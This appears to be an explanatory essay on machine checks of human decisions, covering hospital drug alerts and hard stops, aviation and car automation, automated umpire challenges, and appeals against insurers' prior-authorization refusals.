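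More specific alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and only 4% when the patient had not. They may have assumed that a drug the patient had already taken was safe. A designer could write a separate alert for repeat prescriptions that explains why earlier use does not rule out the risk.

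Making an alert harder to dismiss can also change what people do. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a rule-based checker that flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Of the flagged prescriptions that triggered only a reminder, 1% were never issued. The share was 54% for those that doctors had to revise or justify in writing, and 97% for those that they could not issue without revising.

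The extra effort probably explains only part of this difference, because the hospital used the levels for different kinds of error. Doctors can easily correct a wrong dose, and 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency were never issued, compared with 2% of those flagged for an unsuitable diagnosis. The dose of one nasal spray accounted for 37% of all the prescriptions that the system stopped, mostly after pharmacists tightened the rule for children in April.

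Doctors had to write a reason to proceed with a flagged prescription, and 97% of prescriptions with a reason still went through. When a pharmacist was online, the system sent them the reason, but it issued the prescription if they did not answer within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions. They disapproved of 220, and 139 of those were never issued.

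## Checks that block a decision or act on their own

An alert doesn't help the patient if the doctor wrongly dismisses it. A machine that blocks the order, or takes over and acts, avoids that problem, but its own mistakes are harder to stop. A hospital trial in Philadelphia ended early for that reason.

### A trial of a nearly hard stop

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial with 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals. Half got a new pop-up whenever they ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together.

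HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes the pop-up, which displayed a message that the order could not go through (CPOE is the software in which clinicians enter orders). Clinicians could get past it by entering one particular reason, the prevention of a type of pneumonia, or by phoning a pharmacist. For the other half of the clinicians, a pharmacist phoned them about the combination, as was the usual practice. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls the pop-up a "nearly hard stop" because the way past it was deliberately inconvenient.

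The researchers counted it as a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the block (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the comparison group (13.5%).

The hospital's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so sure to work that withholding it would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that someone monitored patients for harm. Six months in, the board stopped the trial because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm.

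The measure of success could not have detected this problem. A patient who went three days without a necessary antibiotic would have counted as a success, because nobody reordered it within ten minutes. The measure also does not show whether the block prevented any bleeding. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, some for good reason, so legitimate exceptions were inevitable. The software recognised only one of these exceptions, and the rest needed a phone call.

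### Hard stops compared with soft stops

Later research mostly confirms that blocks change what clinicians do. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a Yale University review of 32 papers, four of which compared hard stops directly with soft stops. The hard stops did better in three and no better in the fourth. None of the studies compared how often patients were harmed under each type of stop.

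The wider literature has the same gap. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts of all kinds. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, but only 11 reported patient outcomes. Seven of those found a benefit, and one recorded a rise in surgical infections. Most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria.

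Some of the clearest comparisons concern a laboratory test for *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea in hospital patients. The test can be positive in people who carry the bacterium but are not ill from it. Laxatives also cause diarrhoea, so a positive result in someone taking them can lead to needless treatment.

*Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of stop in one 652-bed hospital. The soft stop told clinicians not to test patients on laxatives, and for six months a doctor contacted everyone who ignored it. The hospital's infection rate did not change under the soft stop, but it fell when a hard stop replaced it. However, US hospitals report infections based on positive tests, so refusing tests can lower the reported rate even if just as many patients are ill.

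*Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) looked at what happened to patients whose tests the hospital refused. At UNC Medical Center, where an earlier alert had had no effect, clinicians from May 2022 needed approval from a specialist in antibiotic use to order a test outside the guidelines. Over about six months, the specialists approved 33 of 53 requests, so the rule was too strict for most of the cases they saw. None of the 20 patients they turned down later received antibiotics for *C. difficile*, and the only one who later needed a test was negative. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* also found no reported harm from delayed tests.

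These blocks were safer than the one in Philadelphia mainly because they delayed *C. difficile* tests rather than warfarin. *C. difficile* causes only 10–20% of diarrhoea in hospital patients, and a clinician can order the test again the next day. A patient waiting for warfarin may develop a clot.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft when a crash into the ground is seconds away. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

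The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a hard turn, after which his jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The system pulled the jet out of its dive less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

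The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with normal flying second, and preventing collisions last. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the airframe or send the aircraft out of control. Normal flying for a fighter includes flying very low and in close formation. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also puts preventing nuisance warnings ahead of recovering the aircraft. The system therefore waits until the last moment, when a pilot in control would already have pulled up.

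The engineers also had to decide how far a pilot could override the system. At first, pilots could always override it. But in tests, the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot interfered for just 0.3 seconds, as the engineer Mark Skoog explains in NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*. The team therefore stopped pilots from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery, but let them pull up harder. Pilots could still shut the system off by pressing a switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

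By the end of testing in 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company has an interest in that count, but the count is more credible than most claims about prevented harm because flight recordings show where the aircraft was heading. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

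### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, it added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

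Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In their 2019 final report, Indonesian investigators found that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of a mistake in an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used switches on the control column to bring it back up. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS could act again, and it did so more than 20 times. The contributing factors the investigators listed included the reliance on one sensor, the lack of any guidance on MCAS in the pilots' manuals and training, and Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react.

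A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

The pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting the electric power to the tail's trim system. Another crew had done this a day before the crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and landed safely. Boeing then told all 737 MAX pilots about the procedure. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 followed it, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. When electric trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. US investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but thought the Ethiopian report should have said more about how the crew had handled the aircraft.

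| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | A crash is seconds away | The nose seems too high |
| What it relies on | Position, altitude and a terrain map | One angle sensor |
| What it does | Levels the wings and climbs | Pushes the nose down |
| What happens next | Returns control to the pilot | Can act again after five seconds |
| How the pilot can stop it | A switch on the stick, or a hard push | Switches that cut power to the tail trim |
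| Whether pilots knew about it | Yes | Not before the first crash |

Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. It now acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling back on the column.

### Automatic emergency braking

Millions of drivers already have automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes without the driver's input when a collision is close. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, estimated its effect using police reports from 16 states and equipment records for 98 million vehicles.

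Cars with the system may be driven more, or by different people, so the researchers compared two kinds of crash. Imagine that cars with the system had 500 crashes in which they hit the car in front, and 1,000 of a kind the brakes should not affect. If cars without it had 1,000 of each, the estimated reduction would be half:

reduction = 1 − (500 / 1,000) ÷ (1,000 / 1,000) = 50%.

PARTS also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the age of the car. These were the results:

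| Crashes | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hitting the vehicle in front, all crashes | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Hitting the vehicle in front, fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |

The first figure rose from 45.5% for cars of model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. All the cars with automatic braking also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit may come from drivers who braked when they heard it. The researchers knew only whether a car had left the factory with automatic braking, not whether the system was switched on.

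The benefit is much smaller for pedestrians and cyclists, which shows that a machine's success at one task is a poor reason to give it authority over a similar one. A person can step into the road with little warning and is probably harder to recognise than the back of a car.

These figures also leave out any car that braked for no reason and was hit from behind. In 2022, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened investigations into Teslas and Hondas after drivers complained of sudden braking with nothing in the way. Its 2024 rule on emergency braking includes two tests for false activation. The car must drive over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, without braking hard. These tests cover only a few of the situations a car meets on the road, so a regulator also needs reports from drivers.

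### Conditions for acting without asking

These cases suggest six conditions that a machine should meet before it stops or replaces a person's action on its own.

1. A person has too little time to act. This was true of the unconscious F-16 pilot and is often true of a driver about to hit the car in front. It was not true of the drug orders, which could usually wait for a call, and after the trial both hospitals went back to having a pharmacist phone the prescriber.

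2. The machine can measure the danger. An aircraft's path either meets the ground or doesn't, and a car can measure how fast it is closing on the one ahead. The hospital software could detect the two drugs but not whether the patient needed both.

3. False alarms are rare. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment for this reason. MCAS may have seldom acted wrongly across all flights, but with a faulty sensor it did so again and again on the same one.

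4. The action does little harm if the machine is wrong. An unnecessary climb usually spoils only a manoeuvre, and a refused laboratory test can wait a day. Needless braking is riskier in heavy traffic, and pushing an airliner's nose down near the ground can be fatal.

5. One faulty input cannot trigger the action. The original MCAS failed this test outright. A drug block can fail it too, for example if it relies on a medication list that still includes a drug the patient has stopped taking.

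6. People know the way out, and it works when they need it. The Lion Air pilots had no guidance on MCAS, and the Ethiopian pilots used the right switches when it was too late for the manual wheel to help. In Philadelphia, clinicians could phone a pharmacist, but four patients still waited too long.

How rare false alarms need to be depends on the harm on each side. If a correct action prevents harm H and a false one causes harm F, automatic action does more good than harm when

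share of actions that are correct > F / (F + H).

If wrongly blocking a drug does as much harm as a correct block prevents, more than half of the blocks have to be correct for the check to do more good than harm. In an F-16, a needless climb does little harm (F) and a correct one prevents a death (H), so under the formula many needless climbs would be acceptable for each pilot saved.

The formula ignores the fact that pilots can turn the system off, which helps explain why the F-16's designers were so strict. Suppose a sensitive version could prevent 98% of crashes while on, but annoyed pilots so much that they kept it on for only 60% of their flying. It would prevent about 59% of crashes overall, assuming the flying was equally dangerous whether pilots had it on or off. A stricter version that could prevent 90% while on, and that pilots kept on for 95% of their flying, would prevent about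 86%.

### Whether an exit invites misuse

A block that people can get past may work as just another alert. In Philadelphia, clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 blocks. At UNC Medical Center, 38% of the test orders outside the guidelines were approved by someone other than the specialists or went ahead with no approval. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysed 583 reported events from 2013 and 2014 in which staff overrode a safeguard. More than 75% of the events reached the patient, although only two caused harm.

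Removing the official way to override a block doesn't solve this, because people find other ways around it. The Yale review described by TechTarget includes a study in which staff seemed to be entering false data to avoid triggering a hard stop. In another, clinicians stopped using a form for chemotherapy notes because it contained a hard stop. Workarounds like these leave the hospital with an ineffective block and a less accurate record.

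An official way to bypass a check can at least let a hospital see who is using it and why. At UNC, a senior doctor emailed 18 of the clinicians who had bypassed the specialists, and three replied that they had not known about the rule. The share of orders that bypassed the specialists fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth. There was no comparison group, and a third is still a lot, but the hospital could see the problem and work on it. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the medication-safety organisation ISMP, recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops so that fewer people try to bypass them.

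The F-16's controls suggest how to design an override. A pilot can't weaken an automatic recovery by nudging the stick, but can end it at once by a deliberate act. A hospital whose system blocks a drug order could similarly require the clinician to give a reason for an exception, release the first dose immediately if the drug is urgent, and have a pharmacist review the case before the next dose.

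### What carries over to learned models

Most of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote down. Emergency braking is a partial exception, since many cars use trained neural networks to interpret camera images. The conditions on time, harm, faulty inputs and exits apply equally to a learned model, because they don't depend on how the system reaches its answer. Simple rules don't make a system safe to give authority to either. MCAS was a simple program, and it responded to a false reading as its designers intended it to respond to a true one.

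Test records are harder to carry over. A system with no failures in 1,670 trials probably has a true failure rate below about 0.2% (3 divided by 1,670), provided that real use resembles the tests. Engineers testing Auto GCAS could list the speeds, angles and kinds of terrain that mattered and try them in combination. Nobody can make a similar list for a language model reading clinical notes, where an unusual abbreviation might change the answer.

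A second model also gives less protection than a second sensor. Angle sensors on opposite sides of an aircraft can fail separately, but two language models tend to make the same mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini. A separate source, such as the pharmacy's records, would be a better check on a model's reading of a patient's notes.

Clinicians can also learn exactly when a fixed rule will stop them, which is much harder with a learned model. One solution is to let the model find possible problems and have a fixed rule decide which of them justify a block. For example, a model might find a penicillin allergy in an old letter. The software would block a penicillin order only if the model could point to the sentence and the pharmacy's records also listed the allergy. Otherwise, it would show an alert that the doctor could dismiss. This would prevent many wrongful blocks,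 but it would not catch allergies the model overlooked, so doctors would still have to ask patients about allergies.

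## Who can ask the machine to review a decision

The checks that automatically block or reverse decisions cover every case, whether or not anyone complains. In tennis and baseball, the machine rules only on calls that players challenge. Cameras track the ball even when nobody challenges the call, so researchers can see which mistakes players let pass.

### The rules in tennis and baseball

The NASDAQ-100 Open in March 2006 was the first professional tennis tournament to let players challenge line calls, according to Scientific American's *Working Knowledge*. In the early years, players had two challenges per set. Later rules allowed three unsuccessful challenges per set and one more in a tiebreak, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Scientific Study Advises Tennis Players to Protest More “Out” Calls*. A player who is right keeps the challenge.

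In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls a strike if the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above home plate, and a "ball" if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Players who want the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) to review a call must ask immediately. Each team starts the game with two challenges and loses one only when the machine upholds the umpire's call. A team that enters an extra inning with no challenges left gets one.

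South Korea's league chose full automation instead, and its machine has called every pitch since 2024.

### Why baseball chose challenges

*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces seven years of American trials. The trials began in 2019 with full automation, in which the machine judged every pitch and sent its call to the umpire through an earpiece. The league added challenges in 2022 and settled on the challenge system in 2024.

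Having the machine judge every pitch was therefore practical, but few players and coaches wanted it. In the league's 2024 survey, 54% of them preferred challenges, 38% wanted umpires to make every call, and 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges, 30% wanted umpires to make every call, and 23% wanted full automation.

One reason was framing, a catcher's skill at receiving a pitch just outside the zone so that it looks like a strike. Full automation would make framing worthless, but under the challenge system it can still influence the umpire's call, and players have a new skill to learn in deciding when to challenge. But league executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would have preferred full automation because it would have spared them scrutiny of every call.

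These are good reasons in a sport, which exists for people to play and watch. They are weaker in an insurance office, where nobody should want to preserve people's skill at getting wrong decisions past a reviewer.

### Choosing the machine's standard

The league also had to decide which strike zone the machine would use. The rulebook defines one but makes the umpire's judgment final, and umpires had long called a somewhat different zone. The machine's zone does not exactly match either one.

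| | Rulebook | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batting stance | 53.5% of standing height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of standing height |
| Shape | A box over the whole plate | A flat rectangle above the middle of the plate |

The league tried a zone based on the batter's stance but could not measure it reliably. It gave up the box because curveballs drop steeply and can clip a corner of it. Those pitches are strikes under the rulebook, but umpires usually call them balls, and players complained when the machine called them strikes. A league official recalled umpires warning that nobody would believe the system if they called such pitches strikes.

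The league chose the percentages partly for commercial reasons. It wanted batters to put more balls in play, because fans like action. Smaller zones reduced strikeouts but produced more walks, so the league settled on a zone slightly smaller than the one umpires were calling.

Over the trials, the top of the strike zone ranged from 51% to 56% of the batter's height. For a six-foot batter, the difference is 3.6 inches, more than the width of a baseball. League officials have put the tracking system's median error at 0.17 inches, so the choice of zone can affect whether a call counts as a mistake far more than camera accuracy does.

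Wang and colleagues argue that a machine with the final say in effect becomes the rule. Umpires appear to have treated the machine's zone as the rule, since their calls moved towards it in 2026. If doctors routinely make a sensible exception to a written guideline, a hospital must similarly choose whether its system will allow that exception. A system that enforces the guideline to the letter will overrule doctors for doing what their colleagues consider good practice.

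### The first season

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, about 4.35 per game, and the machine overturned 5,686 of the challenged calls (54%). According to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49%, and pitchers, who seldom challenged, 40%. Tennis players have usually done worse. At the Australian Open examined in Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?*, about one challenge in three succeeded.

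The 54% covers only the calls that players challenged, so it is not the umpires' error rate and leaves out the mistakes that players let stand. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined calls that were wrong by one to three inches when the affected team still had a challenge. Batters challenged about 19–30% of them, depending on the distance, and the fielding side challenged 31–65%.

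Players can't see the ball's position as exactly as the cameras do. Lee and colleagues found that challenges followed the information players had at the time much more closely than the ball's exact position. Players often let a call stand even when that information suggested it was probably wrong. They may not have noticed the mistake or may have been saving the challenge.

### When a challenge is worth using

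Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, built a model of when to save one. Let q be the chance that the machine will overturn the call, G the gain if it does, and L the cost of having one challenge fewer for the rest of the game. A team should challenge when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

qG > (1 − q)L, which is the same as q > L / (G + L).

The model measures G and L in expected runs (baseball's points). To find G, it compares how many runs teams usually go on to score in the inning after a ball and after a strike in the same situation. L is the value of the mistakes a team could expect to correct later with its current number of challenges, minus the value with one fewer.

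Two first-inning calls show how much the stakes matter. In both, the batting team had two challenges and was one out from the end of its inning.

- Starling Marte had three balls and two strikes, with runners on first and second base. The umpire called a third strike, which ended the inning. A ball would have loaded the bases and was worth 0.782 runs more. A lost challenge would have cost 0.090 runs, so Marte needed to be only 0.090 / (0.782 + 0.090) = 10.3% sure.
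- Nathaniel Lowe faced his first pitch with nobody on base. Changing the strike to a ball was worth 0.032 runs, and a lost challenge would have cost 0.085. He needed to be 72.6% sure.

Marte let the call stand, although the tracking data put the pitch about 2.4 inches outside the zone. Lowe challenged and won. The model would usually have recommended that Marte challenge and Lowe not. It estimates that a batter who saw Marte's pitch as 2.4 inches outside would have had a 39% chance of winning, because batters misjudge pitches and umpires are usually right. Challenging would still have gained about 0.39 × 0.782 − 0.61 × 0.090 = 0.25 runs on average.

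Losing a challenge also matters more when fewer are left. Under the model, a home batter early in a game should be about 47% sure a call is wrong before challenging it if the correction is worth 0.10 runs and his team has two challenges left, and 61% sure if it has one. Lee and colleagues found that real players behaved much the same with one challenge left as with two, except when an overturn looked likely.

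Tennis players seem to judge well when to use a challenge and when to save it. Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues studied more than 2,000 challenges in 35 tournaments in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (2012). Players were more likely to challenge when the stakes were high and when saving the challenge was worth less. Lee and colleagues describe the players' behaviour as close to the best strategy in that study's model.

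Baseball players also lost fairly little through poor strategy. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues fitted their model to the first part of the 2026 season and tested it on 983 later games. The players' own challenges recovered 0.452 runs per game for the two teams together. The model's strategy would have recovered 0.536, or about one more run every 12 games. Correcting every harmful mistake would have recovered 1.347 runs per game, so most of the loss would remain even if players followed the model perfectly. These figures are totals of the value of each correction and don't predict how the final scores would have changed.

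The model's strategy won only 44% of its challenges, while players won 55%, because it took more chances on valuable calls. A high success rate can mean people ask for too few reviews. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, J.T. Realmuto had the highest success rate, at 81%. William Contreras won only 57%, but he made 185 challenges and prevented more runs than any other catcher.

### Who gets a mistake corrected

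Challenges direct machine review to decisions that someone cares about and believes are wrong. They also leave the human decision-maker in charge of nearly every call. In the 983 test games, players challenged only about 3% of the calls they could have. But two people who suffer the same mistake may have very different chances of getting it corrected.

Someone has to notice a possible mistake before they can ask for a review. Baseball players recovered about 42% of the value of umpires' mistakes against the fielding side but only 26% of the value of mistakes against the batting side, possibly because the catcher sees the pitch better than the batter does. A customer whose insurer refuses her without giving reasons is in a worse position than either player, because she can't tell whether the insurer misread her file.

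People could make more accurate requests for review if they had better information. Lee and colleagues describe how some teams in Korea, where a machine rules on every pitch, use hand signals and numbered boards to tell players where pitches crossed the zone. American players see the machine's ruling only on challenged calls, a small and unusual sample. An insurer could do something similar to the Korean teams by showing customers the facts behind each decision and marking the facts that most often turn out to be wrong.

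People also differ in how readily they ask. The psychologist George Mather found that one top-ten tennis player had made seven challenges in 15 tournaments and another had made 52 (University of Sussex, 2008). These were professionals who knew the rules and had a great deal to gain. Differences are likely to be larger among the public, some of whom won't know they can ask.

The cost of losing matters too. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $400 claim and keeps a $100 deposit if the customer's challenge fails. By the rule above, she should challenge if she thinks she has more than a 20% chance of winning. But if losing $100 would leave her unable to pay her rent, that might harm her as much as losing $400 would harm someone else. She would then need a 50% chance, so she might not challenge a refusal that a richer customer with an equally strong case would.

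Baseball limits challenges without charging a fee, and a team loses a challenge only when it turns out to be wrong. This is fair enough in a game, because both teams start with the same number of challenges and can plan how to use them. The rule would be bad for patients or benefit claimants, because someone who had lost two challenges could not contest a serious mistake later. An agency could instead limit repeated challenges to the same decision.

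Some mistakes leave no one with a reason to complain. A wrong call in baseball always hurts one of the teams, and that team can challenge it. But when an insurer pays a claim it should have refused, the customer has no reason to object. If only customers can ask for a review, the process will correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments. That may be acceptable if wrongful refusals do much more harm, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

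### Requests, universal review and random audits

The same 983 games can be used to compare three ways of choosing which calls the machine reviews. For the random audit, the table assumes that the league checks as many calls as the players challenged. Those are a small share of all calls, so the audit would recover the same small share of the value.

| | Calls reviewed per game | Runs recovered per game |
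|---|---:|---:|
| Players' requests | 4.6 | 0.45 |
| Random audit of the same size | 4.6 | 0.04 |
| Every call | 146 | 1.35 |

Each requested review recovered more than ten times as much as a random one would have. But reviewing every call would have recovered three times as much in total as the requested reviews did. Baseball's cameras already track every pitch, so saving money is not a strong reason to rely on requests.

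The comparison changes when the machine also makes mistakes. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 1,000 are wrong. Its review system reaches the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the original decision was right. People challenge 400 of the wrong decisions and 300 of the right ones.

| | Cases reviewed | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions reversed | Mistakes left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
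| Every decision | 10,000 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Requests | 700 | 360 | 30 | 670 |
| Random audit | 700 | 63 | 63 | 1,000 |

Having the machine review every decision doesn't reduce mistakes here, because it introduces as many as it removes. Reviewing only the decisions that people challenge cuts mistakes by a third. A challenge is evidence that a decision may be wrong, so the machine reviews cases in which mistakes are common and has fewer correct decisions to overturn. This advantage would shrink if people mostly challenged cases that are also hard for the machine.

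Random audits are much more useful for measuring mistakes than for correcting them. In this example, the machine reverses 390 of the 700 challenged decisions, or 56%, but the agency can't tell from that figure how many mistakes went unchallenged. If experts carefully re-examined 700 decisions chosen at random, they would find about 70 mistakes. The agency could then estimate that roughly 780 to 1,220 of its 10,000 decisions were wrong, and that most of those mistakes had gone uncorrected.

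An audit can also show which groups rarely ask for a review. If the experts find that the agency wrongly refuses rural and urban claimants equally often, but rural claimants seldom challenge a refusal, the agency could send them clearer letters or review their refusals without waiting for a request.

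## Appeals against the machine's ruling

A machine that corrects people's mistakes will also reverse some decisions that were right. Baseball can let those reversals stand without appeal, because its cameras are accurate to a fraction of an inch and a wrong call will at worst lose a team a game. Patients need a way to appeal an insurer's refusal, because the insurer's software usually has less information about them than the doctor who examined them, and a wrong refusal can prevent them from getting an operation.

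Much of the evidence on appeals comes from US health insurance. Under prior authorization, a doctor decides on a treatment and the insurer checks that decision before agreeing to pay. Insurers increasingly use software for the check, though a clinician may have to approve any refusal. A patient or doctor can appeal a refusal, usually to the insurer first and sometimes to an outside reviewer after that.

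### How often people appeal and win

Medicare is the US health program for older and disabled people, and private insurers run the part called Medicare Advantage. In 2024, these insurers refused all or part of 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

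KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025, and that 67% of appeals succeeded. The insurers did not have to publish what share of refusals people appealed, so 11.5% is still the latest figure for that.

In 2024, 11.5% of refusals were appealed and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals made up 9.3% of all refusals. Nobody re-examined the 88.5% that went unappealed. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 9.3% to 97.8%, so the appeal success rate doesn't show that about 80% of all refusals were wrong.

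Two invented insurers show how the same published figures can hide very different error rates. The reviewers of appeals at both are always right.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong refusals that people appeal | 93 | 93 |
| Correct refusals that people appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Share of refusals that people appeal | 11.5% | 11.5% |
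| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 107 | 707 |

Patients of insurer A appeal mostly when the insurer is wrong, while patients of insurer B appeal about one refusal in nine, whether or not the refusal was wrong. The success rate of appeals is close to the error rate only at insurer B, where the appeals are in effect a random sample of refusals. As with challenges, measuring the error rate requires a random audit.

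A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document. If the doctor forgot to attach a scan and sent it with the appeal, the refusal was reasonable given what the reviewer had, but still wrong for the patient. Better request forms, rather than a better model, would prevent that kind of refusal.

The appeals process can affect how often appeals succeed. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, and the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review, and appeals there succeeded 47% and 43% of the time, respectively, in 2025. Federal inspectors cited by KFF have suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers consider the first appeal more carefully.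 The programs also cover different patients and treatments, which could explain some of the difference in success rates.

None of these figures separates refusals that began with software from other refusals. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, has faced a lawsuit since November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation or nursing care. The *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint court filing, gives each side's account. The patients and families who sued allege that the program compares a patient with earlier patients of similar demographics, and that UnitedHealth made its nurses and doctors follow the result instead of judging each case. UnitedHealth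 replies that physician medical directors, not AI, made the decisions to refuse care. It has also reserved the right to argue that the patients should have finished the official appeals process before suing.

In February 2025, the court dismissed five of the seven legal claims against UnitedHealth. The other two concern the insurance contract, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The court must therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, a narrower question than whether nH Predict was accurate.

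No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

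The original complaint put nH Predict's error rate at 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that reviewers reversed, and news reports repeated the figure widely. The complaint also said that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% describes a tiny and unusual group of refusals.

A record of each doctor's own estimate, made before the doctor saw the program's, would make it easier to settle who really decided.

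### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026, it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies using AI now check requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections for back pain.

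According to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a company should normally decide on a request within three days, or two if delay would endanger the patient. A clinician must review every refusal, but the agency wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible. This gives the software more authority to approve requests than to refuse them, which is sensible if wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly paying for it.

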